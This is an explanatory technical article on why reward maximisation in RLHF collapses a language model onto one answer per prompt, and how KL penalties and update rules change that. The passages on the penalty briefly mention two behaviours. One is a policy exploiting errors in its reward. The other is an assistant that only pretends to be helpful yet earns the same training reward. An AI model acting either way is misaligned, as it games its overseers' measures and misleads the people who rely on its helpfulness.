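# Reward maximisation versus distribution fitting: why RLHF can narrow a language model to one answer per prompt

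## How does fitting a distribution differ from maximising a reward?

A large language model is a computer program that continues or answers text. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet (pre-training), and then adjust it on smaller, more selective material so that it answers questions and follows instructions (post-training). Across these stages, developers use two different training aims. In *distribution fitting*, they train the model to match the probabilities of a reference distribution, such as the answers that people write. In *reward maximisation*, they train it to make the average score of its own answers as high as possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of reward maximisation in language models, and its scores come from human judgements of which answers are better.

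Whether a model is trained to fit a distribution or to maximise a reward affects how varied its answers are. If people answer a request in many different ways, a model that fits their answers well will too. A model that earns the highest possible average reward may give the same answer every time. Researchers call this concentration of probability on one or a few answers to a given prompt *collapse*. Whether collapse is a fault depends on the prompt.

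### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model assigns probabilities to text, as Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts it at the start of his account. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model gives a probability to every possible next token; the program picks one, appends it and repeats. If x is the prompt and y a whole answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the answer is a product:

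p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

For each prompt x, the conditional distribution p(y|x) spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible answers y. Sampling from it twice with the same prompt may therefore give two different answers.

The network computes one number per token, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials (the formula is in UC San Diego's lecture slides on alignment). Exponentials are always positive, so in exact arithmetic a model can bring an answer's probability very close to zero but never to zero.

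A small invented example shows how the two aims differ. The prompt is "suggest a name for a grey cat". Of the people who write an answer, 50% write Smoky, 30% write Ash and 20% write Misty. Other people rate the names on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mean ratings are 0.7 for Smoky, 0.8 for Ash and 0.5 for Misty. The three names stand in for an enormous set of possible texts. Smoky is the most common answer, but Ash has the highest mean rating. People do not always write what they would rate highest, which is one reason developers collect ratings.

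### Fitting the frequencies

The standard way to fit a distribution is maximum likelihood: choose the model under which the observed answers are most probable. In practice developers minimise the *log loss*, the average of −log p(y|x) over the answers in the data. Let q stand for the writers' distribution. For the cat prompt, with natural logarithms throughout, the log loss of a model p is

−(0.5 log p(Smoky) + 0.3 log p(Ash) + 0.2 log p(Misty)).

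What minimises it? The loss splits into two parts:

log loss = H(q) + D(q‖p), where H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) and D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)].

H(q) is the *entropy* of the writers' distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and greatest when all answers are equally likely. For the shares 50/30/20 it is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three names. Changing the model cannot change this number, because it depends only on the writers.

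D(q‖p) is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from q to p, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the writers'. It is never negative, because log t is at most t − 1, so −D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] is at most Σ [p(y) − q(y)], which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when p and q agree everywhere. Maximum likelihood therefore has its optimum at p = q, and the fitted model suggests Smoky 50% of the time, Ash 30% and Misty 20%. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe ordinary supervised training as minimising the KL divergence from the empirical distribution of the training set to the model.

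That result assumes the ideal case, in which the model is flexible enough to represent q and there are enough answers to estimate it. Real training sets often contain only one answer per prompt, and a model that fitted such a set perfectly would repeat that answer. Any spread in a trained model's answers then has to come from what it learned on similar prompts. The cat example avoids this problem by assuming that many people answered the same prompt.

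The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters because the average runs over whichever comes first. D(q‖p), the *forward* direction when q is the reference, averages over what the writers produce. It is infinite if the model gives probability zero to a name that some writers use. D(p‖q), the *reverse* direction, averages over what the model produces, and it is infinite only if the model produces something that the writers never do. Take a model that always answers Ash. Its forward divergence from the writers is infinite because it never produces Smoky or Misty. Its reverse divergence is finite, at log(1/0.3), or 1.20, because 30% of writers also answer Ash. Maximum likelihood uses the forward direction, so it severely penalises a model for omitting names that writers use.

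Pre-training fits a model to general text by maximum likelihood, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with example answers that people have written for the purpose. *Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Park, 2026) presents SFT as imitation learning, with a loss that adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each example answer. The sum follows from the product formula above, since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

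### Training on a score

According to lecture slides from UT Austin, RLHF applies three steps in order to a pre-trained model: supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and optimising a policy on the learned rewards.

**Supervised fine-tuning** produces a model that already answers in roughly the right way, and its answers are then judged.

Asking a person to score every answer during training would be slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the score. But absolute scores are noisy. Sharma's *The Post-Training Frontier*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives the example of summaries of a news story about an earthquake. An accurate summary might get 8.0 and an irrelevant one 1.2, but three raters might give 4.1, 6.6 and 3.2 to a summary that reports the right earthquake and adds "massive damage"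 that never happened. People compare two answers more reliably than they grade one, so the reward model's training data consist of pairs of answers, each with a winner and a loser.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

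Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap makes the preference stronger. If the cat ratings served as scores in this formula, people would prefer Ash to Smoky in 52.5% of comparisons and Ash to Misty in 57%. If all the scores were ten times as large, they would prefer Ash to Smoky in 73%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l)), where y_w is the winner of each pair and y_l the loser. This is the log loss again, so the reward model, like a model trained with SFT, is fitted by maximum likelihood, but to people's judgements rather than their answers.

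**Policy optimisation.** The last step changes the language model so that its own answers score well. In its plain form the objective is

maximise over p: E_p[R(x,y)] = Σ p(y|x) R(x,y).

E_p denotes an average over answers that the model itself produces. In practice, RLHF also subtracts a *KL penalty* for moving away from the starting model. This penalty uses the reverse KL divergence.

How does a program climb this objective when it cannot differentiate a human judgement, or even a reward model, with respect to a choice of words? Sharma derives the simplest method, REINFORCE. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, and substituting this into the sum gives

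gradient of E_p[R(x,y)] = E_p[R(x,y) × gradient of log p(y|x)].

The right-hand side is an average that the program can estimate by sampling. It draws some answers from the model, scores each one, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. Maximum likelihood also raises the log-probability of answers, but those answers come from the writers and all count equally.

Programs usually subtract the current average reward from each reward before making the update. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that this makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it. In the cat example, a model that starts at 50/30/20 earns 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.69 on average, so Smoky is 0.01 above average, Ash is 0.11 above and Misty is 0.19 below. The first small update, averaged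 over many samples, moves probability from Misty to Ash and leaves Smoky almost unchanged. The writers' shares determined the model's starting probabilities, but the plain objective doesn't use them after that.

### From a model of writers to a policy

In a lecture for Stanford's course CS336 on 20 May 2025, Tatsu Hashimoto contrasted what imitation and optimisation require. Imitation requires samples from a reference distribution, so somebody has to have written the answers. Developers don't need to know the probability of each answer, because the samples reflect it. Optimisation requires only a way to score the answers the model produces, even if nobody has written a good one. The language model then becomes a *policy*, a rule for choosing outputs that developers judge by the reward the outputs earn, rather than a model of some distribution.

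Calling the model a policy changes what its probabilities mean. Korbak, Perez and Buckley write that a generative model is supposed to capture a diverse distribution of samples, whereas a policy is supposed to choose the optimal action. In a model fitted to the writers, a probability of 50% for Smoky is an estimate of the share of writers who choose Smoky, and one can check it by asking more writers. In a policy, 50% is only how often the program will suggest Smoky. It doesn't estimate anything, so it can't be right or wrong, and one can only ask whether a different probability would earn more reward.

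Some goals can be stated as a target distribution but not as a reward. The paper on distribution matching by Korbak and colleagues gives the example of a developer who wants half of a model's texts to mention women. A target distribution can specify that proportion directly, but a reward in the usual sense cannot, because it scores one text at a time and the proportion is a property of the whole collection.

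The table compares four ways of answering the cat prompt. The last column gives the chance that the model gives the same name as a randomly chosen writer would.

| Share of Smoky / Ash / Misty | Mean rating | Log loss on writers' names | Entropy | Match with a random writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 (fitted) | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 38% |
| 1 / 98 / 1 | 0.796 | 3.23 | 0.11 | 30% |
| 0 / 100 / 0 (always Ash) | 0.80 | infinite | 0 | 30% |
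| 100 / 0 / 0 (always Smoky) | 0.70 | infinite | 0 | 50% |

Always answering Ash earns the best possible rating, 0.80 against 0.69 for the fitted model. But its log loss is infinite, the worst possible, because it gives probability zero to names that 70% of the writers chose, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A model with a softmax never gives a name exactly zero probability, but it can come close. The model with 98% on Ash rates only 0.004 below the maximum, and its log loss is about three times that of the fitted model. Neither measure is the true measure of quality, since log loss measures how well a model matches what people write and the rating measures how much people like its answers.

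The last column shows that the conflict does not depend on human ratings. Guessing Smoky every time is the best way to predict a random writer's answer and is right half the time, while matching the writers' frequencies is right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) makes the general point that accuracy is highest when all the probability is on the most common outcome, and that calibrating the model to the distribution behind the data lowers it. The paper adds that if the data are themselves people's best guesses, ordinary distribution fitting will also produce a concentrated model. A narrow distribution therefore does not prove that a developer trained the model on rewards.

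### Variety for one prompt and variety across prompts

A model's answers can vary when the same prompt is repeated, and they can also vary because the prompts differ. A reply to *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, helps distinguish these cases. A policy is a conditional distribution, which can also be viewed as a collection of separate distributions, one for each situation. A language model therefore has one distribution over answers for the grey cat, another for the ginger cat, and so on, each with its own entropy.

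The relation between the two kinds of variety is exact. Pool all the answers that a model gives to some set of prompts. The entropy of the pool equals the average entropy within a prompt plus the *mutual information* between prompt and answer, a measure of how much the prompt tells one about the answer:

H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y).

Suppose three prompts arrive equally often, about a grey, a ginger and a white cat. One model always answers Ash for the grey cat, Marmalade for the ginger cat and Snowy for the white cat. Its pooled answers have an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three names, but all of that variety comes from the prompts. The entropy within each prompt is zero, so the model has collapsed completely in the sense defined above. A second model ignores the colour and draws Smoky, Ash or Misty with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for every cat. Its entropy is 1.03, both across the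 pool and within each prompt. Someone who reads one answer to each of a thousand different prompts could easily mistake the first model for the more varied one. Detecting collapse requires sending the same prompt many times.

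## Why does maximising expected reward favour a single answer?

For a single prompt, write pᵢ for the probability of answer i and rᵢ for its reward. The plain objective of reward maximisation is then

J = Σ pᵢ rᵢ.

Each probability enters J multiplied by a constant, so J is linear in the probabilities. This is enough to determine which policies maximise J. When several answers tie for best, how the trained policy divides probability among them depends on how the training program increases J.

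### The best policy

Let r* be the highest reward that any answer earns. The probabilities add up to 1, so

J = r* − Σ pᵢ (r* − rᵢ).

No term in the sum is negative, so J can't exceed r*. It equals r* exactly when pᵢ = 0 for every answer with a reward below r*. If one answer is better than all the others, the only solution puts probability 1 on it. If several answers tie for best, every distribution over them is a solution. With two tied answers, for example, a 50/50 split gives the same expected reward as 99/1 or 100/0.

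Unlike maximum likelihood, expected reward has no diminishing returns as an answer becomes more probable. In the cat example, moving one percentage point of probability from Smoky to Ash raises the mean rating by 0.001, whether Ash already has 30% or 98%. Maximising expected reward therefore keeps moving probability to the highest-rated answer until that answer has all of it. Under maximum likelihood, the benefit of extra probability on a name is q/p, the writers' share divided by the model's, which shrinks as the model's share grows. For a model at 1/98/1, adding a little probability to Smoky improves the log loss about 160 times as fast as adding the same amount to Ash.

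The optimal policy always gives the answer with the highest expected reward, however small its lead. If the mean ratings were 0.701 for Ash and 0.700 for Smoky, it would still always answer Ash. This matters for RLHF because a reward model gives real-valued scores, which rarely tie exactly. Even when people like two answers equally, estimation error will usually make their scores slightly different, and the optimal policy will always give the one with the higher score.

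Exact ties are common when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that J is then the total probability the policy gives to correct answers. A policy that always gives the same correct answer reaches the maximum of 1, and so does one that spreads its probability evenly over all the correct answers.

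### Better exploration and a better reward

Korbak and colleagues, in their paper on KL penalties, distinguish collapse from poor exploration, in which the program never tries the alternatives, and from a reward that measures the wrong thing. Even if the program explored perfectly, by sampling uniformly from all possible texts rather than from the model, the policy with the highest expected reward would produce only the highest-scoring text. If the reward also captured human preferences perfectly, that text really would be the best one, but they argue that developers still would not want a model that produced nothing else.

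Better exploration or a better reward may change which answer the model favours, but J remains a weighted sum of rewards, so it can still be maximised by putting all the probability on one highest-reward answer. Whether this narrowing is bad is a value judgement and more open to dispute. Korbak and colleagues allow that in translation or summarisation there is a case for caring only about the single best output.

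### How gradient ascent treats tied answers

Suppose the household already has a cat called Misty, so the names Smoky and Ash each earn a reward of 1 and Misty earns 0. The model starts with probabilities of 50% for Smoky, 30% for Ash and 20% for Misty. Every split between Smoky and Ash is optimal, so maximising expected reward does not determine which split training will reach.

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive an equation that answers this question for an idealised case. They give each answer its own adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, which the softmax turns into a probability. Training follows the exact gradient of J in continuous time, so the steps are infinitely small and there is no sampling error.

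Raising zᵢ a little raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pₖ at the rate pₖpᵢ. The effect on J is therefore

∂J/∂zᵢ = rᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − Σₖ≠ᵢ rₖ pₖ pᵢ = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) = pᵢ aᵢ,

where r̄ is the current average reward and aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄ is the *advantage* of answer i. Gradient ascent moves each logit at this rate. Since the softmax denominator cancels in a ratio, log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ, and so

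d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ.

The factor pᵢ is there because a policy learns from its own answers. An answer that makes up half of the output contributes half of the learning signal.

In the example the average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 for Smoky, 0.2 for Ash and −0.8 for Misty. Multiplying each by its name's probability gives 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The log ratio of Smoky to Ash therefore grows at a rate of 0.04. Both names earn the same reward, so the ratio grows only because Smoky started with a higher probability. For any two tied answers, the rate is the gap between their probabilities times their shared advantage, here 0.2 × 0.2.

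### Is the collapse exponential and inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues argue from this equation that the log ratio grows linearly, that the ratio therefore grows exponentially, and that collapse onto one answer is inevitable. In their account, the leader's signal pᵢaᵢ keeps growing as pᵢ grows, even if its advantage stays constant.

But the advantage can't stay constant. As the wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of every correct answer approaches zero. Solving the equation for the cat example gives these values. (With a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is about ten exact gradient steps.)

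| Time | Smoky | Ash | Misty | Ratio of Smoky to Ash | Growth rate of the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.67 | 0.04 |
| 5.6 | 60.9% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 2 | 0.026 |
| 32 | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2.0% | 3 | 0.0096 |
| 643 | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.09% | 10 | 0.0007 |
| 70,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0007% | 100 | 0.000007 |

In this example, the ratio ends up growing roughly as the square root of time, so it reaches 10 at time 643 and 100 at about 70,000. At the initial rate of 0.04, it would have reached them at times 45 and 102. A developer who stopped training at an average reward of 0.98 would still have a model that answers Ash a quarter of the time.

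Known convergence rates suggest that this slowdown is general. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients, the shortfall r* − r̄ shrinks at least as fast as C/t for a constant C. The log ratio of two tied best answers grows at a rate no greater than the shortfall, so it grows at most like C log t, and the ratio itself grows at most polynomially, like t to the power C. The constant depends on the problem and the starting point and can be large, as *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) notes. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) questions whether the only rate then proved for softmax policies covers problems with several best actions. The table doesn't depend on that proof, because the three-answer case can be solved directly.

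"Inevitable" holds up better than "exponential", at least for exact gradients and unlimited time. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a mixture of fixed policies with softmax weights. If each policy always gives one particular answer, this is the same problem. They work with vᵢ = exp(−zᵢ) and show that for two answers with the same reward the difference vⱼ − vᵢ never changes. Call it c. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

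pᵢ/pⱼ = vⱼ/vᵢ = 1 + c/vᵢ.

For a best answer vᵢ keeps falling, so the answer that starts ahead keeps pulling away.

The ratio grows without limit. Barzdukas and colleagues leave this open, but it follows from their equations. The rates pᵢaᵢ sum to zero, so the sum of the logits stays fixed. The paper proves that the logits of the inferior answers fall without limit, so the logit of at least one best answer must rise without limit. That must be the one with the smallest v, which started with the highest probability. Its v goes to zero, and its ratio to every less likely rival goes to infinity. Only an exact tie in the starting probabilities, or a start with no inferior answers, would prevent this.

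Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under exact gradient ascent, every answer below the maximum reward eventually loses all its probability. So when the rewards differ, the initial values of pᵢaᵢ don't determine which answer wins, contrary to another claim by Sinha and colleagues. For example, with the earlier ratings of 0.7 for Smoky, 0.8 for Ash and 0.5 for Misty, a model that starts at 80% Smoky, 5% Ash and 15% Misty has an average reward of 0.675. This makes pᵢaᵢ 0.020 for Smoky and 0.006 for Ash, so Smoky gains on Ash at first despite its lower rating, but Ash eventually wins.

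### The same objective with other update rules

In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as independent of the optimisation algorithm and of entropy regularisation, which is a bonus for spread-out probabilities. The claim about entropy regularisation can't be right as stated, because the bonus makes the objective curved and the new optimum gives tied answers equal probability. The KL penalty also changes the objective, but differently. Their theorem covers only expected reward, without either of these terms.

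The claim about algorithms fails even for plain expected reward. Ordinary gradient ascent treats equal changes in two logits as equally large steps, although the same change moves the probabilities much more for a common answer than for a very rare one. The *natural gradient* corrects for this by measuring a step by how much it changes the distribution. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the correction cancels the factor pᵢ. Up to a constant that the softmax ignores, each logit then moves at the rate rᵢ, which gives

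d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ.

The right-hand side is zero for tied answers, so Smoky and Ash keep their starting ratio of 5 to 3 while Misty disappears, and the model ends at 62.5% Smoky and 37.5% Ash. Steps of finite size also preserve this ratio. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a closed form for the natural policy gradient in which each update multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of the step size times the answer's value, then rescales. Tied answers have the same value, so they get the same multiplier. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) extends this kind of update to policies that a neural network computes.

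When rewards differ, collapse under the natural gradient is exponential. If Ash is rated 0.8 and Smoky 0.7, the ratio of Ash to Smoky grows by a factor of e every ten units of time, rising from 0.6 to 10 in 28 units. Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that the log ratio "evolves linearly in their reward difference". This describes the natural gradient, under which equally rewarded answers do not displace each other, but it does not match the equation in their theorem.

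Some update rules even favour variety. In *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021) study a method in which a critic estimates how good each action is and an actor adjusts the policy accordingly. They prove that their version tends towards optimal policies with high entropy, even without an entropy bonus or added exploration. This shows that when several answers earn equal reward, maximising expected reward need not favour the one that is already most likely. The proof covers a simplified decision problem with linear models, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models.

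### What sampling noise adds

Real training methods such as REINFORCE estimate the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. In the version that Lochab and colleagues describe, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant).

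With a 0/1 reward, all correct answers in a group get the same advantage.

Lochab and colleagues find that GRPO, like the exact equation, favours whichever correct answer is already more probable. The expected change in the log ratio of two correct answers is proportional to the gap between their probabilities. They also show that sampling can create a gap between answers that start out equally probable. In a small test environment with three equally probable correct outputs, one came up more often by chance, GRPO amplified the imbalance, and the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary output. Once an answer is rare, it seldom has a chance to recover because it is seldom sampled. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has only a 0.8% chance of appearing in a group of eight.

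Noise can disturb the natural gradient as well. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes its path under noisy rewards as a drift towards the best action plus random scatter that grows with the variance of the rewards. This scatter can randomly change the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers, which would stay fixed without noise.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, make the strongest claim about sampling. Their theorem states that under REINFORCE or GRPO without a KL penalty, the probability of some single correct answer tends to 1, with probability 1. The assumptions are:

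- There are K equally good answers with reward 1 and one bad answer with reward 0.
- Each answer has its own softmax logit, whereas in a language model a change to one answer also affects similar ones.
- The steps are sufficiently small.
- REINFORCE uses the raw reward, without subtracting an average, and a simplified GRPO skips any group whose rewards are all equal.

Dang and colleagues first show that the bad answer's probability goes to zero. They then try to show that random updates among the good answers keep favouring the current leader, but this step has a gap. They show that the ratio of leader to rival grows on average and conclude that its inverse shrinks on average. This doesn't follow, because a ratio that doubles or halves with equal chance grows by 25% on average, and so does its inverse. The GRPO case has a further problem, because the proof gives a lower bound on the noise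 only for groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, and such groups become rarer as the errors disappear.

Suppose REINFORCE is training a policy that gives two correct names with probabilities 60% and 40%, and no longer gives wrong answers. With step size η, drawing the likelier name raises the log ratio of their probabilities by 0.8η, and drawing the other lowers it by 1.2η. The likelier name is drawn more often but gains less each time, so the average change is 0.6 × 0.8η − 0.4 × 1.2η = 0. The log ratio therefore moves randomly, with no average tendency in either direction, and it stays longer at the extremes because most steps there are tiny. After long training, the policy will typically give one name nearly all the time, but which name it favours can still change.

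Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove a weaker result that still shows a loss of variety. Their model finds paths through a network of nodes and earns a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. They assume that its choice of next node depends only on the current node and the target. Once the model stops making errors, the expected KL divergence from an even split over the valid next nodes never falls from one update to the next. This divergence is a constant plus log Σ exp(zₖ) minus the average logit, where the zₖ are the logits. An update leaves the average logit unchanged, and the expected change in each logit is zero, but random changes raise the expected value of log Σ exp(zₖ) because it is a convex function of the logits.

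They also show that policy gradient training with this reward has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the valid paths that the model has just produced. The model is therefore still fitting a distribution, but that distribution is a finite sample of its own answers, and chance differences in each sample carry over to the next. In their experiment with a one-layer transformer and a network of 100 nodes, the model kept losing variety after it reached 100% training accuracy, until it produced only one path for each pair of start and target nodes. Its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued.

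This late loss depends on using the raw reward. If the program subtracts the average reward, every advantage is zero once all answers are correct, so the remaining split stops changing. GRPO subtracts the average within each group. With a 1% error rate and groups of eight, about 92% of groups contain no errors and so produce no update.

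## Does the penalty for leaving the starting model prevent collapse?

The KL penalty in RLHF charges the policy for moving away from the *reference model*, the model from which reward training starts. If p₀ is the reference model's distribution over answers to a given prompt, the objective is

J_β(p) = E_p[R(y)] − β D(p‖p₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy now keeps some probability on every answer that the reference model can produce. But if β is small compared with the differences in reward, the probability left for the other answers can be too small to matter.

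### The target distribution

The divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so the two terms combine into a single sum:

J_β(p) = −β Σ p(y) [log p(y) − log p₀(y) − R(y)/β].

The last two terms in the bracket are minus the logarithm of p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β). Dividing these products by their sum, Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β), turns them into a probability distribution:

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

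In terms of p*, the objective is

J_β(p) = β log Z − β D(p‖p*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when p = p*, so p* is the only solution. It is the *target distribution* of RLHF with a KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give this derivation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and add that the gradient of J_β is −β times the gradient of D(p‖p*). Increasing the penalised objective is therefore the same as moving the policy closer to p*, as measured by the reverse KL divergence.

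Why is this solution spread out when the solution for plain expected reward is not? The penalty has two parts:

−β D(p‖p₀) = β E_p[log p₀(y)] + β H(p).

The first part acts like an extra reward for answers that are likely under the reference model. It is linear in the policy's probabilities, so on its own it would again lead to a single answer. The entropy H(p) is the curved part. As an answer's probability approaches zero, the entropy gained per unit of probability added back to that answer grows without limit. No finite difference in reward can outweigh that gain, so the optimum never gives any answer zero probability.

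If the reference model for the grey cat matches the writers' shares of 50/30/20 and the rewards are the mean ratings of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, the target depends on β as follows.

| β | Smoky | Ash | Misty | Mean rating | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.690 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 50.2% | 33.3% | 16.5% | 0.700 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 37.2% | 60.7% | 2.0% | 0.757 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.008% | 99.992% | almost 0 | 0.800 | 0.0008 |

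At β = 1 the reward hardly changes the reference model. At β = 0.01 Smoky appears under the target about once in 13,000 answers and Misty about once in 16 trillion, so a sample of a thousand answers would probably contain only Ash.

The penalty can't prevent collapse because it is finite even for a policy that always gives the same answer. If that answer is y, the policy's divergence from the reference model is log(1/p₀(y)), which is 1.20 for Ash. At β = 0.01, the penalty for always answering Ash is therefore 0.012, while the mean rating rises by 0.11.

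The exact solution thus has *full support*, meaning it gives every answer a positive probability. This guarantee is weak, because a softmax model has full support even without a penalty. It also holds only if rewards are finite. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution gives zero probability to texts with curses and keeps all other texts in their original proportions, which corresponds to a reward of minus infinity for cursing.

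### RLHF as Bayesian updating

In their paper on KL penalties, Korbak and colleagues interpret the target p* as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, and exp(R(y)/β) is the evidence.

In the cat-name example, suppose a program draws names from the reference model, accepting each with probability exp((R(y) − 0.8)/0.1) and drawing again after a rejection. The acceptance probability is 100% for Ash, 37% for Smoky and 5% for Misty. The accepted names follow the target for β = 0.1 exactly, with 61% Ash, 37% Smoky and 2% Misty. The target is therefore the distribution of the reference model's answers, given that a judge with these acceptance rates approves them.

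On this reading, RLHF with a penalty is also distribution fitting, but the target distribution is built from a reward and a reference model rather than from answers that people wrote. Korbak and colleagues use this to separate two ways training can go wrong. Developers may choose a target that doesn't express what they want, or training may fail to reach the target. Either problem can cause collapse, but they need different remedies.

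They also argue that RLHF succeeds because it fits a distribution, not because it maximises reward. They say that maximising reward without the penalty degrades a model's text, whereas *generative distributional control*, a method that fits a target in the forward direction and is not reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to RLHF's. This is a reasonable argument that reinforcement learning isn't necessary. It gives weaker support to their further claim that the penalty avoids collapse and preserves the original model's diversity, because a posterior can be arbitrarily narrow. Since exp(R/0.1) is exp(R) to the tenth power, the target at β = 0.1 is the same as the result of ten successive updates at β = 1. At β = 0.01, it is the same as the result of a hundred. Treating the reward as that much evidence makes the posterior very narrow. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account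 so far offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

Critics of the Bayesian reading accept the algebra but doubt that p* is the right target. They argue that the optimal action isn't random, so a model should usually give the answer that looks best given the available information. Someone who wants ten different attempts at a problem should reward the tenth for succeeding where the first nine failed. On this view, there is no special reason to stay close to the reference model, and doing so is a stopgap until developers can specify what they care about more accurately.

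How good this reply is depends on how much one trusts the reward. If developers will never be able to give reliable feedback on some tasks, such as judging whether a complicated answer is true, a policy that maximises the reward will exploit the reward's errors. The penalty limits this by keeping the policy close to the reference model, much as a Bayesian keeps some weight on the prior when the evidence is doubtful. The reward model then doesn't have to relearn much of the human knowledge already in the reference model, and only has to be accurate on texts fairly close to those it has seen.

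On another view of the penalty, p* hardly matters. Developers may include the penalty to keep the policy exploring and to make it change slowly enough that the reward model stays accurate. If so, limiting the size of each update might work just as well, at least while training changes the policy only a little. The policy would then stay varied because training stops early, whatever the long-run solution is.

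Some people want a predictor rather than an agent. For them, conditioning is the right operation, because they want to know what the reference model would have written if the text had been a good answer. But a reward doesn't determine a unique condition. Texts by a helpful assistant and texts by an assistant that pretends to be helpful may earn the same reward on every training prompt but differ on other prompts.

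### How large a reward gap does it take?

GX-Chen and colleagues study the target by comparing two answers at a time. The constant Z cancels in a ratio, which leaves

log [p*(y₁)/p*(y₂)] = log [p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, only the last term remains. In their example, the reward gap is 0.1 and β is 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, so the better answer is exp(100), or more than 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. In a small simulation, they confirmed that a policy trained with a weak penalty collapsed onto the answer with the highest reward. A strong penalty gave better but still imperfect coverage of the good answers and left more probability on bad ones.

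Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing β by ten. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula has a natural scale, because exp(R(y₁) − R(y₂)) is the odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. The target multiplies the reference model's odds of y₁ over y₂ by these preference odds raised to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 even a 60/40 preference multiplies the odds by about 58.

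The penalty has more influence over long texts than the example of short cat names suggests. Two essays can easily differ by 50 in log-probability under the reference model because they contain hundreds of tokens. At β = 0.001, that difference offsets a reward gap of 0.05. However, the penalty favours whichever text was likelier to begin with and does not encourage variety as such.

The formula also shows when the policy switches from a familiar answer to a better one. Two answers are equally likely under the target when

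β = (R(y₂) − R(y₁)) / (log p₀(y₁) − log p₀(y₂)).

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gave them log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. Under the formula, the preferred answer should change at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the grey cat example, the preference switches between Smoky and Ash at β ≈ 0.196, where they each have a probability of 46.6% and Misty has 6.7%.

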